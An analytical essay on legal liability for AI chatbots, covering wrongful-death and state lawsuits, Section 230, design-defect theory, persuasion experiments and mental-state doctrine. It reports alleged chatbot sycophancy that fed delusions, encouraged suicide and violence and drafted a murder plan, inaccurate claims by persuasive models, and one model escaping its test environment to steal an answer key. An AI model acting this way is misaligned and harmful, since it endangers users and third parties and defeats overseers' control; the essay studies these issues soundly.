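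Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. In a federal lawsuit, his estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions for months, telling him that he wasn't crazy and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. His mother's estate is suing in state court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the son's case because the two cases overlapped. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, but he did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its output is speech.

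According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he pointed out that a model encouraging delusions that lead to suicide may be a different problem from one encouraging delusions that lead to violence against others. This distinction will still matter later because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew about. Evidence that OpenAI knew some users were becoming suicidal might therefore help the son's estate more than the mother's.

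Adams also illustrates an advantage of this view, which is that nobody has to show she used or relied on ChatGPT. Courts in California and Florida have let injured bystanders sue manufacturers for decades. The landlord, who never used the chatbot that discussed his van, would be in the same position.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, about a harmful product. The harms they list include violence, suicide, dangerous medical advice, delusions and poor tax advice. The First Amendment is less of an obstacle to this main charge than to the families' suits, because the statements at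 issue are OpenAI's own claims about its product, and the Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising. The weakness of such a suit is that a company could respond by promising less without changing the model.

### Why Section 230 may not help

Social media companies have defeated many suits with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. The section stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a threat on Facebook, the victim generally can't sue Facebook as though the company had written it. A chatbot's developer has a weaker claim to this protection because its own model generates the chatbot's replies.

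The Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, says the defence does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases. The National Law Review more cautiously expects some companies to try it. Caution seems right, since a model may copy a passage from someone's website, and Character.AI's users write part of the description for characters they create. But the more a company emphasises its own choices in shaping the output to claim speech rights in it, the harder it is for the company to argue that someone else provided the information.

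Plaintiffs can sometimes get past a motion to dismiss by suing over what a chatbot said. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with defamation claims against Google, whose Bard chatbot had allegedly spread false accusations of sexual assault. She relied on ordinary defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

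### Tailoring as a feature

Plaintiffs in all of these cases describe tailoring as something the developer chose to build. The seven suits that the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. One of them concerns Zane Shamblin, who died at 23. The law firm McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) explains that this suit objects to ChatGPT's human-like design and displays of empathy. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to keep them engaged and dependent.

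In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia (2025) also objected to "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids." Her lawsuit alleged that Character Technologies used Sewell's data to hold his attention so that it could collect more data from him. In November 2026, a new lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for his murder, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

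These features differ a good deal in how easily a plaintiff could describe an alternative design and in whether a court could judge the feature without judging what the chatbot wrote.

| Feature | Possible alternative | What users might lose | Does the claim depend on the replies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No age check | Verify age before allowing romantic role-play | Some privacy and convenience | Hardly |
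| Saved memory | Leave it off by default, or exclude health and emotional matters | Continuity, and sometimes safety | Only partly |
| Claiming to be human | Train the model to admit that it is software when someone sincerely asks | Very little | Yes, but only on one question of fact |
| Displays of empathy | Use a plainer tone, especially in a crisis | Comfort that many people value | Yes |
| Agreement with the user | Train the model to disagree when accuracy or safety requires it | The pleasure of being told they are right | Yes |

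Memory is the clearest case of profile tailoring, and a developer can switch it off, but that doesn't make it a defect. A model that remembers a user's hospitalisation could be more careful with her the next month. Adaptation within a conversation is different because a chatbot that ignored what the user had just typed would not work. A plaintiff can't call adaptation itself the defect, but can complain that the model adapts in a harmful way, for example by becoming more agreeable as the user becomes more paranoid.

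### Whether the design is more than the words

The obvious objection is that the harm comes from the chatbot's words, not from an age check or a memory setting. Sewell and Soelberg read those words, and their families blame the effect the words had on them. The court in the Netflix suit rejected a similar attempt to sue over targeting rather than the show. Conway's reasoning is vulnerable to this objection. She said that the design made the harmful conversations possible, but a printing press also makes a harmful book possible, and *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* still didn't count as a defective product. Some of her design features are also words, such as "uhm", or patterns in what the model writes, such as agreement.

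Supporters reply that a developer could remove the features and still let the model teach the same facts. ChatGPT could have told Winters what dysautonomia is, and even that some patients manage it at home, without calling him brave for avoiding the hospital. A model can explain to Maria what happens if she pays late without telling her that her anger at the tax office is wise. The mushroom book's publisher, by contrast, could have avoided liability only by checking or cutting what the book told its readers. If a developer can correct a feature and leave every fact and argument available, a suit over the feature threatens much less of what the First Amendment is meant to protect.

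That reply works well for age checks and for software that claims to be a person, but less well for warmth, because the Constitution protects tone as well as information. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court protected a man who went into a courthouse wearing a jacket with an obscenity about the draft, although he could have made the same point politely. A court that ordered a chatbot to be less sympathetic would have to explain why *Cohen* didn't apply. Agreement falls somewhere in between. Even a viewpoint-neutral rule against it would require the model to tell some people they are wrong.

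A more practical objection is that the alternative design test assumes engineers decide what their product will do. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers can't say precisely why a model chooses one word over another. It suggests that the usual test may therefore fit badly. But a plaintiff doesn't need to explain why a model wrote a particular sentence. She can compare two versions of the model on the same thousand conversations and count how often each encourages someone who is planning to hurt himself. If the safer version answers ordinary questions just as well, it is a good candidate for a reasonable alternative design.

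Causation is harder to prove, because the safer version would still fail sometimes. A model that encourages suicide a tenth as often might still have encouraged it in this case. The plaintiff has to persuade a jury that it probably would not have, and to do that she will usually have to show them the transcript. The chatbot's words then become evidence even if the claim is about its design.

Strict liability would make the constitutional problem worse. A developer that had to pay whenever its model's words contributed to an injury would have as much reason to block whole subjects as the bookseller in *Smith v. California* had for stocking fewer books. A negligence claim over the same design is constitutionally safer because the developer can defend itself by showing that it tested for the danger and fixed what it reasonably could.

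## Whether tailoring makes AI more persuasive

Much of the argument over chatbots assumes that tailoring a message to the listener makes it more persuasive. If a general pamphlet about unpaid tax would persuade Maria as much as a chatbot's reply about her own Friday payment, a court would need some other reason to treat the reply more strictly than the pamphlet. Since 2023, researchers have tested the assumption on tens of thousands of people.

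The experiments make different comparisons, and people who cite them often confuse these. Some compare a conversation with a fixed text on the same subject. A few come close to comparing a chatbot that responds to the user with one that keeps to a script. Many compare a message written for a known profile with one written for anybody. Albert Ohralik's hospital visit was a conversation, while the letter in *Shapero* was tailored to a profile and involved no conversation. An experiment on conversation may therefore be weak evidence about profile tailoring, and vice versa.

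### A conversation against a page of text

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 models, covering 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 100, argued for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statements again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

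Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message by an AI model instead of talking with it. A message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more than the message did. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation moved it 3.6 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

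*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no such advantage in two smaller American studies, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on controversial topics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view in a generic message, a message tailored to the person's background, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview," which tries to draw out the person's own reasons for changing their mind. Nearly all of these moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. The conversations did not clearly beat the generic message, even though the chatbot in the six-turn argument also knew the person's background.

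Argyle and colleagues could detect differences of about 2 points, so they should have seen an advantage as large as the British one. But their conversations were short and their model was older. The British result probably deserves more weight because its sample was much bigger and it held for two models, though that isn't enough to assume that conversation is always more persuasive.

It is also unclear why conversation persuaded people in Britain more than a 200-word text did. A nine-minute conversation has room for far more material, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A longer text with the same claims might have closed much of the gap, but they didn't test one.

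### Responding to what the user says

To isolate the effect of adapting to a user during a conversation, an experiment would need to compare two chatbots that argue for the same length of time with the same facts, one of which ignores the user's answers. None of these experiments makes that comparison, so the evidence on the kind of tailoring most like Ohralik's visit is indirect.

The best-known candidate is the work of Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and to give the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then rebutted that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none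 as false. (Costello and colleagues have since posted a correction archive for their data, so the exact figures may change.)

The researchers suspected that earlier debunking attempts had failed because the counterevidence was not compelling or tailored enough. Their result is consistent with this but doesn't show which of the two mattered, since a compelling rebuttal that didn't address the believer's own reasons might have worked too.

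*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a follow-up experiment with 955 people, varied whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert, and whether the model used a human-like tone. Neither made a significant difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that human mannerisms are what let chatbots change beliefs, although the experiment tested only one debunking session, whereas Sewell Setzer role-played with a chatbot for months.

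Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to optimising each reply by training a scoring model, called a reward model, to predict from the conversation how much a given reply would persuade the user. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. On openly available models, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 points. On commercial models such as GPT-4.5, it added only 0.6 points. The chosen replies tended to contain more factual claims, so the reward model may just have learned to pick replies that would persuade anyone.

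Techniques that depend on listening did surprisingly badly. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest method in the American studies. In the British studies, "deep canvassing," in which the chatbot draws out the user's views before arguing, did worse than a bare instruction to be persuasive. This may be entirely because both techniques take up time the chatbot could have spent arguing.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) is the smallest study and has the most striking result. It describes 24 people who each held four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual reality headset. The chatbot argued against opinions that the participants had chosen. In two of the conversations, it also received readings of their heart rate and pupil size after each turn. Nobody told the participants about these readings during the first half of the session.

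While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole session, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and in 12 of 46 without. Once people knew about the sensing, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but everyone learned of it halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice could also explain the change.

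The study is worrying, but it doesn't prove that reading someone's pulse makes a chatbot more convincing. The researchers gave the model either both the readings and an instruction to infer the person's state and adjust its tone, or neither, so the instruction could account for part of the effect. The model also asked fewer questions when it had the readings, and people may find a chatbot more persuasive when it makes statements. Even without the readings, the model could respond to what people said, so the study measures the effect of adaptation beyond what ordinary conversation already allows.

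### Writing for a known profile

There is much more evidence on profile tailoring, and since 2024 it has become less favourable to the idea that tailoring makes AI more persuasive. In February 2024, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues) reported that personalised messages from ChatGPT and GPT-3 influenced people more than other messages did, based on seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total. In one, participants compared iPhone ads written for extraverts and for introverts, and the more extraverted they were, the more they liked the extravert's ad. In another, people who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion would pay about $33 more for the phone in the extravert's ad.

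Most of these studies, however, compared a message that matched the reader with one that matched somebody else. That shows people dislike ads written for a different personality, but not that a personalised ad beats a good ordinary one. The last study, with 297 people, did include generic ads, but the researchers produced them with prompts as plain as "Write a short ad for a Nike Sneaker", which are less demanding than a copywriter's would have been. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also found that people were more persuaded by political ads that matched their personality.

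Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, made the test of tailoring harder by asking GPT-4 for the most persuasive generic message it could write. They gave 8,587 Americans a message on one of four political issues. Some read the generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to up to nine facts about them, such as their age, religion and party. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and the generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Using nine facts worked no better than using one. When GPT-4 used the wrong person's details, the effect fell to 3.1 points, significantly below that of the generic message. Tailoring a message to wrong information may therefore reduce its effect by more than accurate information would increase it.

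Teeny and Matz objected that this didn't show AI tailoring was useless. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, and said they had always expected that tailoring might have an advantage with other methods or later models.

For a while, one experiment seemed to show that tailoring makes AI more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with those facts than when it was a human without them.

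The 81.2% figure is an increase in the odds, not in the number of people persuaded. If two debaters are equally good, the odds that either one is more persuasive are 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, so GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 64.4% of debates (1.812 out of every 2.812), leaving aside ties.

The relevant comparison for tailoring is between GPT-4 with personal facts about its opponent and GPT-4 without them. The original article reported a significant advantage for GPT-4 with the facts, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributed this to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds of persuasion, with a plausible range from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. Only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, too few to establish whether the facts helped. Human debaters did no better when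 they had the facts.

The earlier figure still circulates. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, from October 2026, cites the 81.2% as evidence that a chatbot can individualise its influence "during the exchange." But GPT-4 received the facts before the debate began, and the figure compares it with humans. (The paper does sensibly warn against applying any such figure to health.)

In the big British experiments, personal information about the user made models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, ideology and party. Averaged over all the methods, this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, or about a twentieth. No method added more than 1 point. Every model could pick up information about the user during the conversation, so a profile may have added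 little. That can't explain the results for single messages, where the generic version had no conversation to draw on.

Results from experiments with real money are just as mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people six short appeals for cancer charities, some written by GPT-4.5 and some by humans, and let them donate from a 10-cent bonus. In the first study, with 658 people, appeals tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored appeals raised more, with each drawing an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for each generic appeal.

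The second study's 13.7% improvement is weaker evidence for AI tailoring than it looks, because it combines posts by GPT-4.5 and human writers. The study reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first study, while new human writers wrote appeals for people like themselves. Readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness and its generic ones 4.94. The improvement might therefore come more from the human posts, although the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human posts in how much tailoring helped.

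### Facts, training and accuracy

If giving a chatbot a user's profile makes it only slightly more persuasive, other factors must explain why some chatbots persuade better than others. Hackenburg and colleagues measured several of these factors on the same scale.

| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a profile of the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Telling it to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
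| Choosing each reply with a reward model, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| OpenAI's later post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (estimate) | 1.6 | 10.6 |

OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o in August 2024 and another in March 2025. According to the researchers, the two were about the same size and differed in their post-training, yet the later version was much more persuasive. Nothing suggests that OpenAI intended this. A developer can evidently change how persuasive its model is by far more than tailoring to a user's profile does, perhaps without noticing.

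The more persuasive version was also less accurate, with the share of accurate claims about 13 percentage points lower. When told to argue with facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the 500 conversations the researchers expected to be most persuasive, opinion moved by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

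The errors themselves don't seem to persuade people. In one test, researchers told a model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. More likely, the errors occur because a model that has to keep producing facts runs short of true ones. This is still bad for the listener, who comes away with a changed opinion and some false beliefs.

### From points to people

An effect of 0.43 points is the average movement along a scale, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. Estimating how many people did so requires assumptions about where they started on the scale.

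Suppose 10,000 people rate their support for a tax rise, and their ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25 points. Half oppose the rise, with ratings below 50, and half support it. Suppose also that a chatbot moves everyone by the same amount. An ordinary persuasive conversation adds 8.5 points, which turns the about 1,330 people who started between 41.5 and 50 into supporters. Giving the chatbot a profile of each person increases the shift to 8.93 points and adds roughly 65 more supporters.

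The choice between a message and a conversation matters more than tailoring. GPT-4o's message, at 6.1 points, would move about 960 people across the midpoint, and its conversation would move about 1,410. If everyone's shift faded at the rate the British follow-up found, between 520 and 600 of those 1,410 would still be on their new side a month later.

These numbers depend on the assumptions. If most people held extreme views, far fewer would cross the middle. But the example shows why a small effect might still concern a developer. If someone told the model to persuade ten million people, a profile would make 65,000 of them switch sides, at 65 in 10,000. No single user, though, could plausibly say that the profile had made the difference for them.

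### Months of contact, vulnerable users and serious acts

Adam Raine and Scott Winters both used ChatGPT for months, while almost every experiment described here involved a single session, usually of a few minutes. Researchers contacted some participants again after a month or two, but only to measure how much of the effect had lasted. No participant returned every night, so these studies don't show whether influence builds up with that kind of use.

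The participants were mostly paid volunteers from survey websites. Hackenburg and colleagues admitted only adults and turned away anyone who failed a short writing test. The average results may be a very poor guide to how a 14-year-old would respond, or someone who is losing touch with reality. Nobody can ethically test whether a chatbot can talk a suicidal person into dying. There were a few hints that people respond differently. For example, Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages persuaded Americans aged 46 or over more than younger ones.

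The outcomes were also mild. People moved a slider, rated an ad or gave away a few cents, which is much less drastic than burning a van. It was uncertain whether liking an ad even led people to pay more for the product. In the last of their iPhone and climate studies, Matz and colleagues found that people preferred matching messages but didn't offer significantly more money after reading them.

The profiles also contained fairly basic information, such as age and party affiliation, which a campaign can buy. ChatGPT's saved memories of Winters were far more intimate. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that tailoring might work better with some background information that is harder to get.

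Perhaps the biggest gap is that most of these chatbots argued against what people already believed, and all of them were instructed to persuade. The lawsuits mostly describe a chatbot that had no such instructions and kept agreeing with what the user already thought. A technique that barely shifts a sceptic might have a large effect on someone who already half believes that his neighbours are poisoning him, but experiments on changing minds can't settle whether it does.

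### Which legal comparisons fit the evidence

Within those limits, the evidence fits the decision in *Shapero* fairly well. If a profile increases the effect of a political conversation by 5%, and often adds nothing to the effect of a single message, courts have little reason to reduce a speaker's protection just because the speaker knows the listener's age or politics. The evidence also weakens a common argument for special rules, that personal data lets AI find the perfect words for each voter. The ruling for Netflix looks sensible for the same reason, though targeting a child known to be in despair remains untested.

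The large British study partly supports *Ohralik*. It suggests that conversation is more persuasive than text, which is roughly what the Supreme Court assumed about lawyers soliciting clients at the bedside. But the justices worried about pressure, and in these experiments the number of claims seems to matter more. Their concern about people having no time to compare options may apply better to chatbots, since hardly anyone can check 25 claims in nine minutes. Someone using a chatbot at home can at least stop and look things up.

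*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reviewed seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. The gap was 0.02 standard deviations, well within chance. This is the most useful evidence for the view that encouragement by a chatbot should count as it would from a person. Results varied a lot between studies, the models are now old, and only one of the 12 comparisons involved tailoring. Still, the review gives more support to treating a chatbot like an ordinary human speaker than to treating it as having extraordinary persuasive power. Its findings can't be applied to a relationship like Michelle Carter's with Conrad Roy, because the humans in these studies were strangers or people the readers never met.

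These chatbots persuaded people mostly with claims and arguments, the kind of influence the First Amendment protects most firmly, and they did worse with several of the cleverer psychological techniques. This gives some support to those who favor free speech protection, because it makes AI persuasion in general harder to describe as manipulation. That support is limited because many of the claims were wrong. An adviser's duty of competence addresses this problem, and it applies whether or not tailoring makes AI more persuasive.

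The product view probably gains the most support, because the 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o came from choices OpenAI made before any participant used them. A developer could run the same comparison before release, and a plaintiff could run it afterwards.

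## Whose intention and foresight count when one model talks to millions

A developer can measure before release how persuasive its model is and how often it encourages people to do harm. But that doesn't mean anyone at the company wanted it to tell a man to burn his landlord's van, and usually nobody there has read the conversation. A prosecutor charging solicitation or incitement has to prove intent, which is the main legal obstacle to treating a model's reply as targeted encouragement. A design defect claim avoids this obstacle because it doesn't require intent.

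### Looking for intent inside the model

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, think the model is the wrong place to look for intention or foresight, because AI "is not sentient, and it doesn't have any state of mind." That was easier to say in 2023, when models mostly answered questions. Tone describes a later incident in which a model escaped from the environment where OpenAI was testing its hacking abilities and broke into outside systems to get the answer key. It is hard to describe this without saying that the model was trying to get the answers. Still, purpose in criminal law means consciously wanting a result, and courts have no way to find out whether a model consciously wants anything.

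The dispute may matter less than it seems, because even if a model had intentions, a claimant would still need a reason to hold the company responsible for them. The model itself has no money and can't go to prison. Employers are liable for many wrongs their employees commit at work, and a court might one day extend that rule to models. For now, Henderson and colleagues expect courts to treat the company as having acted when it deployed the system, even though no employee chose the reply. That would not settle what the people at the company knew or wanted.

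### Recklessness and *Counterman v. Colorado*

American law grades mental states. People act with purpose if they want a result, and with knowledge if they are practically certain it will follow. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence, the lowest grade, means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken.

The Supreme Court chose between these grades in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Over about two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a musician who never replied. When she blocked him, he opened new accounts. One message read, "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." She cancelled performances and began carrying a gun. A Colorado court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison for stalking after asking only whether a reasonable person would have found the messages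 threatening.

The justices threw out Counterman's conviction by seven votes to two. According to Howe, in *Justices throw out Colorado man’s stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*, they required proof of recklessness, meaning that he was aware others could regard his words as threatening violence and sent them anyway. The majority worried that under a purely objective test, people would hold back harmless remarks for fear that a jury might misread them.

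Recklessness would suit claims against developers much better than purpose does, since a company can knowingly run a risk without wanting the harm or having heard of the victim. But *Counterman* is about threats, and other exceptions to free speech protection have their own rules. The Volokh Conspiracy lists purpose for incitement and negligence for libelling a private person. In a passage quoted by the law blog Legal Insurrection, the justices explained that incitement needs the higher standard because strong protest against the government is "commonly a hair's-breadth" away from advocating lawlessness.

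That reason is about political speech. It protects the man's hour of argument with the chatbot about rent strikes, but it has little to do with a private reply urging him to burn a particular van on Saturday. A state could argue that such a reply is closer to a threat than to a rally, and that recklessness should be enough, as Massachusetts had already accepted in Michelle Carter's case. The argument is reasonable, though it would be hard to reconcile with *Hansen* if the charge were solicitation.

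Justice Barrett, dissenting in *Counterman*, would have dropped the mental-state requirement altogether, because neither a threat's value nor its potential for injury depends on what the speaker intended. Henderson and colleagues propose something similar for false statements by AI. They would hold a company liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing the risk. Their proposal covers only defamation, but the reasoning extends easily to encouragement, because a suicidal user is in as much danger from an unintended reply as from an intended one. But mental-state rules also protect listeners, who would lose useful answers if developers had to pay for every unintended sentence.

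### Failing to stop a wrong and helping with it

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of people attacked by the Islamic State at an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter and other social media companies. A federal statute allows suits against anyone who aids an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance." The relatives argued that the companies knew the group was using their sites, did little about it, and recommended its posts.

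The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing," according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*. The recommendation algorithms sorted the Islamic State's posts the same way as everyone else's, and the companies' failure to remove the group was mostly "passive nonfeasance," or failure to act.

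The Court left some room for other claims. Henderson and colleagues point out that a company that deliberately chose to promote a terrorist group's posts might be liable on weaker proof of what it knew, because its help would be more direct. That helps a plaintiff suing over a chatbot, which writes its own replies. Henderson and colleagues still expect the case to rule out liability for all but the most extreme AI replies. General knowledge that a model sometimes helps criminals would probably not be enough.

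In March 2026 the Court narrowed this kind of liability further, though only for copyright. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox Communications more than 163,000 notices about connections used to share music illegally. Over two years Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion.

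All nine justices sided with Cox (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). Seven of them held that a provider is liable only if it intends its service to be used for infringement, which a plaintiff can prove by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service with no significant lawful use. Knowing that particular accounts were used for infringement and leaving them connected was not enough. Ochoa objects that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. The seller of a video recorder never learns which buyers break the law, but a service provider may find out and then has to decide whether to keep serving them.

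A chatbot is a service in this sense, and a developer can learn more about a user than Cox could. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, who agreed only with the result, stressed that a notice identified an internet connection rather than a person, so the infringer could have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. A chatbot account usually belongs to one person, and its transcripts may include the names of people the user wants to hurt.

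### Four places to look for a mental state

If the model's own intentions are out of reach, a court could look for the necessary mental state in four places.

| Mental state | Possible evidence | What it could support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's purpose in training | Instructions to the people who rate replies; internal messages | Solicitation or aiding a crime | Few developers want users to commit crimes |
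| Developer's knowledge of a failure rate | Test results; counts of past incidents | Negligence, perhaps recklessness | It doesn't identify a crime or a victim |
| Developer's notice about one user | Automatic flags; staff reviews; complaints | Negligence, or aiding if the model keeps helping | Warnings are often ambiguous |
| Operator's instructions | The hidden text given to the model | Anything up to solicitation, against the operator | It may reveal nothing about the developer |

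Henderson and colleagues describe how a criminal purpose might arise in training. Suppose a company tells its raters to make the model always helpful and says nothing about refusing criminal requests. A rater then knowingly rewards replies that help with crimes. Because the rater works for the company, a court might treat this as the company's own act. Henderson and colleagues expect such lapses to be rare. A criminal purpose is even harder to find in training that rewards agreement or warmth, because a company can want users to keep talking without wanting them to commit crimes.

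Operators' instructions are more promising evidence because they are written down. An instruction to push users towards a particular crime would come close to proving purpose. An instruction never to contradict the user, in an app sold to people in distress, looks more like recklessness. Henderson and colleagues think it makes sense to shift responsibility towards outsiders the more they modify a system, although a developer might still be negligent for making harmful changes too easy.

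If the developer then learns what the operator is doing and keeps supplying the model, the legal consequences are unsettled. The *Cox* majority would excuse an internet provider in that position. But in trademark law, a 1982 Supreme Court decision makes suppliers responsible if they continue to supply someone they know, or have reason to know, is infringing. The trademark rule seems better for a developer whose customer runs a chatbot that coaches burglars, since the developer can end that one contract without affecting anyone else.

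### A hundred failures a day

Knowledge of a failure rate is the hardest of the four to judge. Suppose people have 100 million advice conversations with a model every day, and the model encourages serious harm in one of every million. That makes an average of 100 harmful conversations a day. If the failures occur independently, the daily total will nearly always be between 70 and 130. The developer could therefore predict each day's total fairly well without knowing which users will be involved.

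This doesn't show that the developer intends the harm. In *Cox*, Justice Sotomayor noted that courts can sometimes infer intent when someone knows a consequence is "substantially certain" and goes ahead anyway. Applied to the daily total, that rule would mean the developer intends 100 harmful conversations a day. But a carmaker also knows that some of its cars will kill people, and people don't generally think it intends the deaths. Sotomayor avoided this result by asking what Cox knew about specific users, and on that approach the daily total wouldn't show that the developer intended any of the harmful replies.

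Recklessness is a closer question because it depends on how one describes the risk. A failure rate of one in a million sounds trivial until it is stated as 100 failures a day. Henderson and colleagues say courts will have to decide whether a company needs to know only that its chatbot might cause someone's death, or that it was trying to persuade a particular person. The average can also mislead. If one conversation in a thousand involves somebody considering serious harm, and all the failures occur in those 100,000 conversations, the failure rate for people at risk is one in a thousand. A developer that knew this and reported only the average would struggle to call the risk insubstantial.

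Running a risk is reckless only if the risk is also unjustifiable. Suppose an easy change to the training would prevent 90 of the 100 failures. A developer would find it hard to defend refusing to make that change. The remaining ten failures would be just as foreseeable, but if foreseeability were enough for liability, no developer could release a model. Liability depends on whether the developer took reasonable steps to reduce the failures, which is the usual question in a negligence case.

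This risk is partly like a mass publisher's, because one set of training decisions exposes every user to it. A publisher that knew its mushroom guide contained an error could also predict that some readers would fall ill, but it would have printed the same page for everyone without knowing who would rely on it. The model writes a hundred different replies, each to a person who has just described their situation, and that description may contain everything needed to avoid the harm. So comparing the failures to repeated private acts better shows what a reasonable developer could prevent, though it exaggerates what the company knew about any one failure.

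Henderson and colleagues also worry that the law could discourage testing. A developer that tests for dangerous replies and trains them away creates evidence that it knew about them, so the safest legal course might be not to test. Courts can partly prevent this with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A court could also treat careful testing as evidence of reasonable care.

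### What OpenAI knew about two users

In June 2025 OpenAI's misuse-detection systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a user in Canada who had described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI banned the account without telling the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). About a dozen employees had discussed alerting the authorities, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that management decided against it. Police allege that Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 more in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026.

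News outlets quote OpenAI's threshold for calling the police differently. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the account had not revealed a "credible or imminent plan" for serious physical harm to others, while The Decoder has "credible and imminent risk." Someone with a convincing plan but no date would meet the first threshold but not the second. The second wording has the same weakness as the imminence requirement in *Brandenburg*, which exists to protect speakers from punishment and is a poor guide to when a company should call the police.

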